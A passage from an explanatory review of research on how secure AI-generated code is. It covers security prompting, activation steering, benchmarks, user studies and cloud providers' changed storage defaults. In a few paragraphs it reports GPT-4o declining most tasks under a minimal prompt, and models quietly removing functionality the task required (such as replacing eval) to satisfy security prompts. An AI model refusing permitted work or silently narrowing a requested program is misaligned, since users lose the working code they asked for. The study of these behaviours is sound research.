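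It is harder to say whether the training added knowledge or only a habit of reporting. Some of what it added was probably knowledge of which flaws the researchers counted. Their list had nine types, including a missing default case, where a script has no instruction for handling an unexpected value. GPT-4 hardly ever reported that type, but its prompt did not define the nine types, whereas CodeLlama had been trained on thousands of labelled examples. CodeLlama's lead over GPT-4 is therefore not a fair measure of the difference in the models' security knowledge.

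The researchers also trained CodeLlama on two configuration tools and tested it on a third. It improved considerably on Puppet and Chef scripts, which suggests that it learned something more general than each tool's syntax. On Ansible scripts it barely improved, from 0.371 to 0.417 when writing them and from 0.387 to 0.403 when inspecting them.

Ordinary training on code may even weaken the habit. Meta made CodeLlama by training its general-purpose model Llama 2 on large amounts of additional code. Llama 2 scored higher than CodeLlama both when writing (0.394) and when inspecting (0.396). One comparison is not enough to settle this, but the result would make sense if public code rarely includes comments about its flaws.

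All these scores measure whether a model points out a flaw, not whether it removes the flaw. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model writes the password `secret` into the script and adds a comment advising the user to take it out. The comment helps only users who read the script.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for security knowledge in the numbers that a model computes as it works, known as its activations. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, did this with six small open models. They showed each model pairs of code snippets for the same task, one secure and one insecure, and recorded the activations when the answer was the secure snippet and when it was the insecure one. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction associated with security:

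v = average activations for secure answers − average activations for insecure answers

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of answer separated clearly along such a direction, v. The researchers then compared v with the activations for individual words of code. The activations for a function that stored passwords safely pointed along v, while those for a function that used the outdated method MD5 pointed the other way.

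To test whether this information affects what the model writes, they added a multiple of v to the activations as the model generated code. In one example, subtracting v produced a database query that an attacker could manipulate, and adding it produced a safe one. Both cases used the same prompt, which contained no security advice, so the model must already have been able to write the safe query. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes a similar method that also made the models' code more secure.

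Wendlinger and colleagues show experimentally that models' activations contain information about security and that changing those activations changes the code. Their conclusion that models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities as they write them may be too strong, because a model could contain such information without having anything like a clear judgment that its code is unsafe.

Another study, *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026), suggests that models often have no internal verdict on whether a program is vulnerable. It examined eight models using pairs of vulnerable and secure C programs. The models' activations reliably indicated which program in a pair was riskier, but simple classifiers did poorly at labeling single programs as vulnerable or secure. The best score was about 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper acknowledges that a more complex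 method might extract more information.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wendlinger and colleagues also included both versions of the code in their prompts when they measured the direction. Small models may be fairly good at telling which of two versions is safer but much worse at judging one version alone. A model writing a new configuration has only its own version to judge. Naming a goal gives it something to compare that version with, which may partly explain why a short sentence about privacy had such a large effect on Claude's Terraform files. None of these experiments tested that explanation, and outsiders can't repeat them on Claude or GPT-5.4 because the companies don't release those models' activations.

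## How much does asking for secure code help?

If models have security knowledge they don't use, asking for secure code should get them to use some of it. Asking improved the security of Claude's Terraform files and of the short programs that Xu and colleagues tested. Experiments with larger applications have found much smaller gains, and in some of these experiments the security instruction also reduced the number of applications that worked.

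If a model responds to a security reminder by writing an app that crashes at the login page, a study that looks only for flaws may count that as an improvement, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. The most informative experiments therefore test each program for both function and security and report how many pass both tests.

### A general reminder

The SusVibes benchmark shows how much code remains unsafe when an agent gets a general reminder about security. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built it from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A programmer had originally written each feature with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed each feature, described what it should do and had an AI agent rewrite it. They then ran separate tests for whether the new code worked and whether it contained the original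 flaw.

Claude Sonnet 4, running in the SWE-Agent framework, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, more than any other combination. Only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, even though its instructions included a reminder to consider security.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tests commercial coding agents on 200 tasks of this kind, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) adds Anthropic's models up to September 2026. Endor Labs tells every agent to follow security best practices and doesn't count solutions that an agent looked up or remembered from its training data.

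| Agent and model | Tested | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | By September 2026 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | By September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
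| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Secure results rose about sixfold while the agents got the same general advice, so the improvement probably came from the models and the agent software. Skill at writing working code doesn't fully explain the improvement, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 solved the same number of tasks in Cursor, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many securely.

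Even Fable 5.1 left a flaw in more than half of its working solutions. The rate in everyday programming is probably lower, because every task in the test is one that a person once got wrong. Endor Labs also sells a security tool for coding agents, so it benefits when they score poorly. More importantly, every agent received the reminder, so the results can't show how much it helped.

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, did vary the reminder. In May 2026 they gave Python tasks to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three versions of the instruction:

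- **Plain:** asks for code that solves the task, as a casual user might.
- **Production:** adds that the model "should be writing production code", for example with debugging output switched off.
- **Weakness:** also gives information about the type of flaw under test, warns that a scanner will check the code and asks for code that is secure.

With the weakness version, the scanner Semgrep still found a flaw in 23% of programs on average. In 12.7% of cases, the program had a flaw but passed its functional tests, so a user who tried it out would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

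These versions differ less than their names suggest. The production version doesn't contain the word "secure". The researchers also had phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized" added to the tasks themselves, so even the plain version could include a hint about security. The 23% doesn't apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already led a model to write flawed code.

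Some prompting guides recommend giving the model a role, such as security engineer. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the role. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which an expert role led to more secure coding, but every version of its own prompt gave the model the role of senior software engineer.

### Naming the weakness

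A user who knows which flaw to worry about can name it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SusVibes with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent. In one test, the agent picked the likely types of flaw from a list before it wrote any code. In the other, the researchers told it the right type.

The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5% when the agent picked the vulnerability types and to 15.1% when the researchers named the right one. That is five or six more of the 186 tasks, which could partly be chance. The total number of working solutions fell by 13 when the agent picked the types and by 3 when it was told the right one. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been working and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected part of the request.

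The agent was also not very good at picking types. It chose about seven per task, although most tasks had only one relevant type, and still missed the right one at least a third of the time.

Naming the likely flaws has a much larger effect on short programs. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote safe C++ code 94.4% of the time with guidance on the flaws likely in that task, but only 14.1% with guidance on randomly chosen flaws. The figures for Java were 95.8% and 66.9%. A SusVibes feature averages 175 lines in a project of more than 200,000 lines, so an agent that knows the type of flaw still has to work out where it could arise.

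Ma, Ma and colleagues report larger gains in a July 2026 poster, *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*. They wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts covering nine programming languages and gave them to eight models from 2025. One prompt in each pair contained a common risk, and the other added security guidance. Some of the risky prompts were vague, some didn't say where the program would run, and some asked for something insecure, such as skipping a website's certificate check. Reviewers judged the code with the help of scanners and GPT-5.

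Every model wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time without the added guidance. The guidance reduced the vulnerability rate most for Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 45%, and least for Qwen3-4B, by 37%. If these are relative reductions, as seems likely, a vulnerability rate of, say, 60% would fall to 33% for Claude and 38% for Qwen.

Both prompts in the poster's printed example ask for secure code. The guidance adds a numbered list of common Python risks, starting with command injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run commands. At least part of the reduction therefore measures the effect of adding a list of named risks to a general reminder.

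The guidance helped least when the request conflicted with security. Up to 19% of the answers to these requests went from secure to vulnerable, and the net gain fell to 12 percentage points. Many of these reversals could be due to chance, because the study compared separate random answers. Ma and colleagues treat them as a weakness of the guidance. Without guidance, 52% of the answers were vulnerable and 48% were secure, so a gain of 12 points would leave 40% vulnerable. Pairing unrelated answers would produce a reversal in about 19% of cases (0.48 × 0.40).

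The researchers also reworded these requests to make the function follow safe practice, so the task changed a little. They did not test whether the code worked, so it is unknown whether asking for secure code made working code less likely.

### Requirements written for the task

BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, has a model build the complete server side of a web application, checks that the application works and then attacks it. In the original tests, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 62%. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) has since added 40 scenarios.

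One of BaxBench's prompts lists security requirements that match the benchmark's own attacks. A real user could not write it, because nobody knows in advance exactly which attacks to expect, but it gives a rough upper limit on what a prompt could achieve. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares this matched prompt with a prompt that has no security reminder and one with requirements drawn automatically from a security knowledge base. Each run covered 28 applications. The table shows how many of the working applications withstood every attack.

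| How the model worked | No reminder | Matched prompt | Requirements from the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| As an agent, with the framework FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| As an agent, with the framework Flask | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Total | 51 of 73 (70%) | 49 of 58 (84%) | 58 of 67 (87%) |

The matched prompt raised the share of working applications that were secure from 70% to 84%, but the number of secure applications fell slightly, from 51 to 49, because the number that worked at all fell from 73 to 58. The prompt reduced the number of applications that worked but were open to attack from 22 to 9, mostly by producing more applications that didn't work. A broken application exposes nobody's data, but repairing it may remove a protection.

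The requirements from the knowledge base did better, with 58 secure applications, but six fewer applications worked. The gain came from the direct requests and FastAPI, while with Flask the number of secure applications fell from 18 to 15. With 28 applications per run, differences of this size are not very reliable.

Xu and colleagues also tested their method, in which a model first works out the likely risks, on BaxBench. Security improved most for programs written in Go, and slightly fewer of the applications worked.

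### Letting a program write the instruction

Einstein and colleagues suspected that people are not very good at writing security instructions, so they had a program search for better ones. SecureForge starts with 25 common types of flaw and has a model invent harmless-sounding tasks for each. It keeps the tasks that lead to flawed code and repeatedly rewords the latest versions until it has about 80,000 tasks.

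The search then starts with a generic instruction. The model under test uses it to write code, and Semgrep scans the code. GPT-5.4 reads the scan results, including each flaw's type and line number, and rewrites the instruction to prevent those flaws. The program keeps the versions of the instruction that work best and repeats the process.

On new tasks, the resulting instructions cut the rate of flawed programs by up to 48%, and about as many programs passed their functional tests as before. On 203 real requests from developers to coding agents, none of them used in the search, the instructions also raised the share of programs that both worked and had no findings by up to 13.5%.

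This is the best result for an instruction with little or no loss of working code, but Semgrep was used both to guide the search and to measure the outcome. The search could produce an instruction that avoids the patterns Semgrep recognises without making the code as much safer against an attacker as the Semgrep results suggest. Another model wrote the functional tests, and the programs were single Python files, much simpler than a SusVibes project. An instruction tuned for one model may not suit another. The paper puts the cost of a search at about $150, but its figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million come to $750.

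### Does the total number of flaws fall?

Urmi and colleagues dispute that security prompts reduce flaws overall. In August 2026 they reported an experiment with two old models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on 424 Python tasks that invite insecure code. Their minimal prompt asked only for complete and correct solutions, and a structured one also set out the format and style of the answer. Three more prompts added a request for secure code, with or without naming well-known security standards, and the strictest also warned of malicious users. They checked the resulting code with the scanners Bandit and CodeQL.

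The share of GPT-4o's programs with at least one finding fell only from 76.3% with the structured prompt to 72.0% with the strictest. Llama's fell from 75.0% to 65.0%, but not steadily. The severity of GPT-4o's findings changed more, with high-severity findings falling from 20.8% to 13.6% of the total and low-severity ones rising from 32.0% to 43.5%. The researchers conclude that prompts mostly redistribute risk.

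The percentages don't establish that the number of findings grew in any severity category. Suppose the structured prompt led to about 1,000 findings, of which 208 were high severity, 471 medium and 320 low. If the strictest prompt led to 100 high, 316 medium and 320 low, the shares would match the reported ones almost exactly. The total would have fallen by about a quarter, and no category would have grown. The share of programs with a finding might not reflect such a fall, because a program that goes from five flaws to one still counts as flawed. The paper reports percentages rather than the number of findings, so readers can't rule this out. In SecureForge, severe and medium findings both became rarer, and the ratio between them stayed about the same.

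Urmi and colleagues' warning about refusals is better supported. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o produced no usable code for 338 of the 424 tasks, mostly because it declined, and Bandit flagged only 59 programs. With the structured prompt, GPT-4o attempted nearly all the tasks, and the number of flagged programs rose to 289. That count alone would misleadingly suggest that a clearer prompt made GPT-4o five times more dangerous.

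The same effect can make a security prompt look better than it is. Bandit flagged 279 of Llama's programs with the structured prompt and 176 with the strictest, a drop of 37%. But Llama also wrote 99 fewer programs with the strictest prompt. If its code had been as risky as before, that alone would have cut the number flagged to about 205. Llama writing less code therefore explains roughly 74 of the 103 fewer flagged programs, and safer code explains at most about 29.

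Findings can also drop because the model replaces or removes an unsafe element that the task requires. In the answers to 15 tasks that the researchers read, GPT-4o did this in 3 tasks with the structured prompt and in 9 or 10 with the security prompts. Llama made fewer such changes, 1 with the structured prompt and 3 or 4 with the others. In one example, GPT-4o replaced `eval`, a Python command that runs any text as code, with a restricted alternative. This change would help a user who only wanted to calculate a formula, but the program would no longer work for one who needed to run arbitrary code.

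The choice of scanner also affects the results. GPT-4o often replaced `os.system` with `subprocess`, a safer way to run system commands. Bandit flags even careful uses of `subprocess` as low severity, so a flaw that had been fixed could be counted as one that had only become less severe.

Two studies, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Urmi and colleagues, took tasks from the CyberNative collection, but one found that asking for secure code had a very large effect and the other found almost none. The studies tested different models and programming languages. Xu and colleagues named the flaws likely in each task, whereas Urmi and colleagues gave general guidance. One study used a trained model to judge the code, and the other used scanners. Changing one of these factors at a time on the same tasks would show which matters most.

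### Existing code and standing instructions

Coding agents also pick up patterns from the code already in a project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested how this effect interacts with a security reminder. In November 2026, they had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 build 96 web backends in folders that already contained other applications. The task was the same each time, but the existing applications were either secure or insecure.

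Insecure neighbouring code reduced the share of working and secure applications by 3.4% on average compared with an empty folder, although the agents didn't need that code for their task. The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where the average gap between secure and insecure surrounding code was 35.4%. The tests on those projects also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Telling agents to match the existing style made them copy more flaws. A general security hint or a warning about the existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

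When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asking an agent to check its code afterwards may therefore help more than reminding it about security at the start. In a Supabase project, an agent might also copy a `using (true)` policy from an old table to a new one, but the experiment didn't test this.

Developers can also put a security reminder in an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of every session. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested files that discouraged safety checks. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, no more than chance could produce. These results don't show what a file asking for secure code would do. SecureForge provides closer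 evidence, because a developer could save one of its instructions and send it with every request.

### Access control and public data

Most of these gains concern flaws other than public exposure. In Urmi and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the scanner findings in GPT-4o's code with the structured prompt involved running system commands or loading untrusted data. Missing login and permission checks were not among the ten most common types. Scanners like these mainly detect dangerous operations in the code, so they may not detect a missing check.

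Debug code left switched on, which can expose data on a public site, made up 0.9% of the findings in GPT-4o's code with the structured prompt and between 2.1% and 3.5% with the security prompts. The numbers are small, but there is no evidence in them that asking for secure code deals with this problem.

SecureForge did look for missing authentication, one of only two types of flaw that its optimised instructions didn't reduce as much as the others. Einstein and colleagues suggest that who must log in depends on the overall design, which a single file may not show. The same would apply to the `patients` table. A model can't learn from a general rule whether a receptionist should see a diagnosis, the way it can learn to avoid `eval`.

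Tests that attack a running application are better at detecting such faults. Sun and colleagues included incorrect permission checks among their seven types of flaw, and SusVibes has tasks on access control, but the main results of both combine all types. Those results don't show how much a reminder helps with access control alone.

One SusVibes task closely resembles the exposures in Lovable's and Moltbook's apps. Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices, once served its error log through a route that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 spent the first part of the session reading the project's code for logins and file serving, found that files served this way skip the login check, and wrote a version that requires a login. Every other combination that Endor Labs had tested with the same instruction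 to follow security best practices failed this task.

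## Do more skilled users get safer results?

One explanation for exposed databases is that they are a "skill issue", slang for a failure that is the user's fault. On this view, a model will write a safe app for anyone who knows how to ask for one.

"Prompting skill" covers several abilities, though. Suppose the owner of a clinic asks an AI agent for an app with a `patients` table. The owner needs to describe clearly what the app should do, know that the data needs protection from strangers, and ask for that protection. Somebody then has to check that strangers can't access the data in the finished app. A doctor who writes very precise instructions may not know that a browser can query a database directly, and a security specialist who writes hasty prompts may still catch the open table before launch.

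### Writing a clear request

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested the effect of prompt clarity alone. They wrote 165 Python tasks and worded each one in four ways. The best version fully described the inputs, outputs and logic. The second left a few edge cases unspecified, and the third omitted important details such as data types and error handling. The worst gave only a general business goal, with requirements that contradicted each other. All four versions were about the same length, and none mentioned security.

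The researchers gave these prompts to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how many of the working programs had a flaw.

| Type of flaw | Complete request | A few gaps | Important details missing | Vague and contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Error handling | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protections such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
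| Injection | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |

The clarity of the request made a large difference to access control but almost none to injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command. Wang and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to write code that handles user input is unsafe, however clear the request is. Access control depends more on working out the logic of the task, which is hard to do from a vague description.

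Access control flaws are also the type closest to public exposure. In access control tasks, the rules about who may do what are part of the app's function. "Each patient may see only their own record" describes what the app does and also protects the data, so a complete description will probably include it even if its author isn't thinking about security. This may explain much of the difference.

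The jump to 49.8% probably overstates the effect of vagueness, because the worst prompts also contradicted themselves. Fewer of the resulting programs worked, and the table excludes those that didn't. The rise from 15.0% to 27.8% is a better estimate, since the prompts with missing details had only mild contradictions. All the tasks were single functions, so none involved a real cloud database.

The experiment measures the effect of bad specifications rather than of unskilled users. The researchers labelled their best prompts "Expert Engineer" and their worst "Programming Novice", but no novices wrote any of them. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a real novice who got a useless program would probably complain and try again, adding some of the missing details.

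Small losses of wording seem to matter much less. Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, took 150 programming requests and removed one phrase or clause at a time. This gave them 4,320 shortened prompts for each of three programming languages, which they ran through three open models. Most of the removals made no difference to security. In Python, where flaws were most common, the share of flawed programs rose from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen 2.5, from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4 and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene-V2. (The paper's text calls this a decrease, but its own counts show an increase.)

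Even this small rise may come from the mix of requests rather than the missing words. A long request has more phrases to remove, so it contributes more shortened versions than a short one. If long requests tend to describe riskier tasks, the average will rise even if removing words has no effect.

The same problem affects the most dramatic result. When the researchers removed something from the sixth sentence of a Python request, every program from Qwen and Phi-4 had a flaw. But few tasks have requests long enough to include a sixth sentence, and those tasks may lead to flawed code even with nothing removed. Comparing each shortened prompt with its own original would show whether the removal caused the flaws.

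### Knowing what to ask for

Real users rarely mention security. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy et al., 2025) studied 82,843 ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that contained code. In 1,214 of the English ones, a scanner found a security problem in ChatGPT's code. Another model classified the users' follow-up messages and found only six requests about secure coding. Most users asked for more code or for help with a bug.

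These users had not seen the scanner's findings, and some were probably doing homework or small experiments where the flaw was harmless. But ChatGPT also sometimes used software packages that don't exist, and no user suspected it in the English conversations where this happened.

Professionals rarely ask for security either, even when they know it counts. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers for two Java tasks: setting up an encrypted connection to a server, and letting an app count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told them in advance that their code would be judged for security.

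Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. The other two rated their own knowledge of security highly. One of them got working code and then asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot made several recommendations, but the developer did not act on them.

The other developer told Copilot that it was a "security expert". The code in its first answer accepted any server's certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Copilot fixed this only when the developer asked it to double-check the code.

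Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a similar role on a larger scale. They gave five newer models 1,126 of the requests that had led ChatGPT to produce flawed code. Some prompts told the model to act as a security researcher, some warned that the code had a security issue, and some included the scanner's report. Risk scores for most models were lowest when the prompt included the report, while the security researcher role did not consistently lower them.

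The score measures the average severity of the flaws, not their number. A program with one severe flaw scores 5. Adding nine minor flaws makes the program worse but lowers its score to (5 + 9 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.4. The experiment therefore can't show which prompts made code safer overall, but it does show that the prompts changed the mix of flaws only slightly.

### Do experienced developers write safer code with AI?

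Early user studies mostly compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave five short programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students. Of these, 33 could use Codex, an early OpenAI model. On four of the tasks, a smaller share of the people with Codex wrote secure code than of those without it. On a task that involved opening files only from one permitted folder, 12% of the people with Codex wrote secure code, compared with 29% of those without it. On a database task, 36% of the people with Codex left the database open to injection, compared with 7% of those without it.

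The difference across all five tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), which is unsurprising with only 14 people in the comparison group. People who had never taken a security class also did worse (p = 0.049). Only 1.0% of the prompts mentioned security.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect. In that study, 58 students programmed a shopping list in C, and those who used another early OpenAI model produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those who worked without it. Both studies used models that are now very old, and neither shows whether skilled users benefit more from an assistant than unskilled users do.

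*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. The researchers asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build the login and link-management functions of a small web application. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third the paid version, and a third no AI. Developers scored one point for each of five common weaknesses they avoided. The average scores were 2.07 with free Gemini, 2.26 with paid Gemini and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not statistically significant.

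Developers with more years of programming experience scored higher, but the effect was small. The correlation between experience and score was 0.2, so experience accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores (0.2² = 0.04). The paper gives two different estimates of the same effect, a 43% and a 23% increase in the odds of avoiding a weakness.

Developers with security experience scored no better than those without it, averaging 1.95 points against 2.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The measure of experience was crude, since it grouped people who had taken one course with people who had a career in security.

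The study does not show that experienced developers scored higher because they wrote better prompts. A third of the developers had no AI to prompt, and the researchers did not see what the others typed. Several experienced developers said they checked and corrected Gemini's code, which could explain the higher scores just as well.

In the Copilot study, nobody produced fully secure code, with or without AI. Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the harder task from 45% to 91%, but all the solutions to that task, from both groups, lacked the same three protections for the Google login.

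These user studies covered related mistakes, made mostly with older tools. None measured whether people left a storage bucket or database open to the public, and none compared the code of novices and professionals using the coding agents of late 2026.

### Checking the result

The evidence that skill matters is somewhat better for checking the AI's code. In the study by Perry and colleagues, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the AI had suggested. On the database task, people with security experience copied 7% of the AI's suggestions unchanged, compared with 25% for people without it. The experienced people may have written more of their own code rather than checked the AI's more carefully, but either way they relied less on the AI's suggestions.

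Most people don't notice when their code is insecure. After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked the developers whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Every solution had at least one weakness, but only three developers disagreed after working with Copilot and eight after working without it. In Jost and colleagues' study, one of the Gemini users said they trusted its code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to judge it.

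In early 2026, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (*From Prompting to Verification*) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups were about equally aware that generated code can look right while hiding deeper problems, but they differed more in what they did about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

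Job title may not explain the differences between the three groups. They were no longer significant when Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI and how much they programmed without it. People who spent more time programming without AI reported checking more often. But the researchers relied on these self-reports and did not examine any code. Someone who says they "always check" may only run the app to see if it works.

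That kind of check won't reveal an open database. A careful novice might also log out to see whether the patient records disappear. The records would disappear from the screen, which would reassure the novice, but a stranger could still request them with the public key. An agent could write a test for this in seconds, but the owner has to know to ask for it.

### Is exposure a "skill issue"?

There is a reasonable case that more skilled users get safer results. Short additions to a prompt do change the result, as they did for Claude's Terraform files. Mousavi and colleagues added a request to "review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to 38 of the saved Copilot chats, and Copilot then corrected 13 of the 14 connections that had allowed outdated encryption. A person could paste that request into a chat without knowing anything about encryption.

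The same sentence did much less for other flaws. Copilot added a missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases, and it neither added nor mentioned the three missing protections for the Google login. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between flaws when they had models review their own code for security. On the worst prompts, the review reduced injection flaws from 31% to 20%, but access-control flaws only from 50% to 42%. A copied instruction can't supply missing facts about who should see what, and with complete requests the access-control rate had been 14% without any review.

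If pasting one sentence is enough, "skill" is also a strange word for it, because pasting takes no practice and an app builder could add the sentence to every request. The user needs to realise that there is a danger. Someone who has never heard of row-level security can't ask for it by name, but they could still write that each patient may see only their own record, and a plain goal like that may be enough for a good model. If they believe the login page already ensures this, though, they have no reason to mention it.

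The "skill issue" explanation also implies that professionals should do clearly better, and so far the evidence for that is weak. Counting every developer who doesn't ask for security as bad at prompting, however good they are at programming, would make the explanation true almost by definition. It would also put 42 of the 44 professionals in the Copilot study in that group, so bad prompting would do little to explain why one app leaks and another doesn't.

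Even if professionals did expose less data, their prompts might not be the reason, because they may also choose a safer backend, read the code and test it. To separate these causes, researchers could have novices and professionals build the same small Supabase app with the same agent, and save every prompt. They would then rerun the prompts with nobody checking the results, and query each finished database without logging in. Any remaining difference between the groups would come from their prompts. Both groups would also inspect the finished apps, to show how much checking helps.

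## What have cloud providers changed in their defaults, and does it protect generated code?

A secure default setting protects people even if they don't ask for protection in their prompts. Amazon, Microsoft and Supabase have all tightened their defaults since 2023. Amazon and Microsoft did so before the term "vibe coding" was in use, while Supabase made its changes partly with AI agents in mind.

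### The changes and their dates

Amazon S3 has offered Block Public Access since 2018, and from then on AWS's website turned it on for every bucket created there. Buckets created by code had it only if the code enabled it. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that, starting in April 2023, AWS would turn on the block and disable access control lists for all new buckets, including those created from the command line or a configuration file. The rollout began on 5 April and had covered every region by the end of the month (AWS, 2023).

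For more than four years, buckets created through the website had a safeguard that buckets created with Terraform lacked unless the file's author added it. Language models mostly produce buckets defined in code, so the 2023 change matters more for generated code than the 2018 one.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, stores files in containers within storage accounts. Containers were already private by default, but the account settings let users make them public. Chakraborti (2023), in *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts*, announced that new accounts would block anonymous access by default. The change applied from September 2023 to accounts created on Azure's website and from November 2023 to those created by code. Customers can opt out. One who served website files from public containers commented that they didn't know whether the change would affect them.

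Supabase changed its defaults in 2026, first by making databases harder to explore. In January, Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) announced that new projects would no longer have GraphQL, a second way of querying the database, switched on automatically. A February notice with the same title, *Breaking Change* (2026), removed the public key's access to a description of the database's structure. Neither change restricts access to the tables themselves, so a stranger who guesses that a clinic's database has a table called `patients` can still request it.

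The larger change is to the automatic grants, which had left row-level security as the only barrier. Under the new default, browsers cannot reach a table in the standard part of the database until someone writes a grant for it. This affects a lot of generated code, since AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

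| Service | Date | New default | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | April 2023 | Public access blocked and access lists disabled on all new buckets | Existing buckets |
| Azure storage | September 2023 (website), November 2023 (code) | No anonymous access in new storage accounts | Existing accounts |
| Supabase | 11 March 2026 (new projects), 8 April 2026 (all) | Public key can't fetch the database's structure | Access to the tables themselves |
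| Supabase | From 30 May 2026 (new projects) | New tables closed to browsers until someone grants access | Existing tables |
| Supabase | 30 October 2026 (existing projects, as scheduled) | The same for any table created after that date | Existing tables |

Google leaves more to the customer. In Google Cloud, an owner can block public access to a bucket, a project, a folder or a whole organisation (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*). In Firebase, if a developer writes no rules, access to the database depends on whether they picked Locked mode or Test mode when creating it.

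AWS and Microsoft updated their announcements to say their rollouts were complete. The evidence for Supabase is more mixed. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026), an article on a news site for developers, reports that the new default reached new projects over several weeks from 30 May. As of 20 October, the article still gave 30 October as the date for existing projects, and Supabase (2026) listed no postponement in its changelog that month.

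That makes the October step likely but doesn't confirm it, and Supabase has delayed changes before. In January it expected to switch off GraphQL for new projects within about three weeks, but its April notice gives 18 May. The owner of an older project can check which default applies by creating an empty table with SQL and requesting it with the public key. The request returns a permission error under the new default and an empty list under the old one.

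### One clinic app under the old and new defaults

Suppose a model writes a clinic app that stores scans in a bucket called `clinic-uploads` and diagnoses in a table called `patients`. The code doesn't specify who can access either.

In 2022, the bucket would have had no block, but it would also have had no policy or list that let the public in, so a stranger who typed the address of `scans/0041.pdf` would have got an error. Today the bucket also has the block, and the stranger gets the same error. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring software, describes buckets as private by default, as AWS does.

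Under Supabase's old default, automatic grants let anyone with the public key download every diagnosis in the `patients` table. With the new default, the same SQL creates a table that the visitor's role, `anon`, can't access, so the database returns an error.

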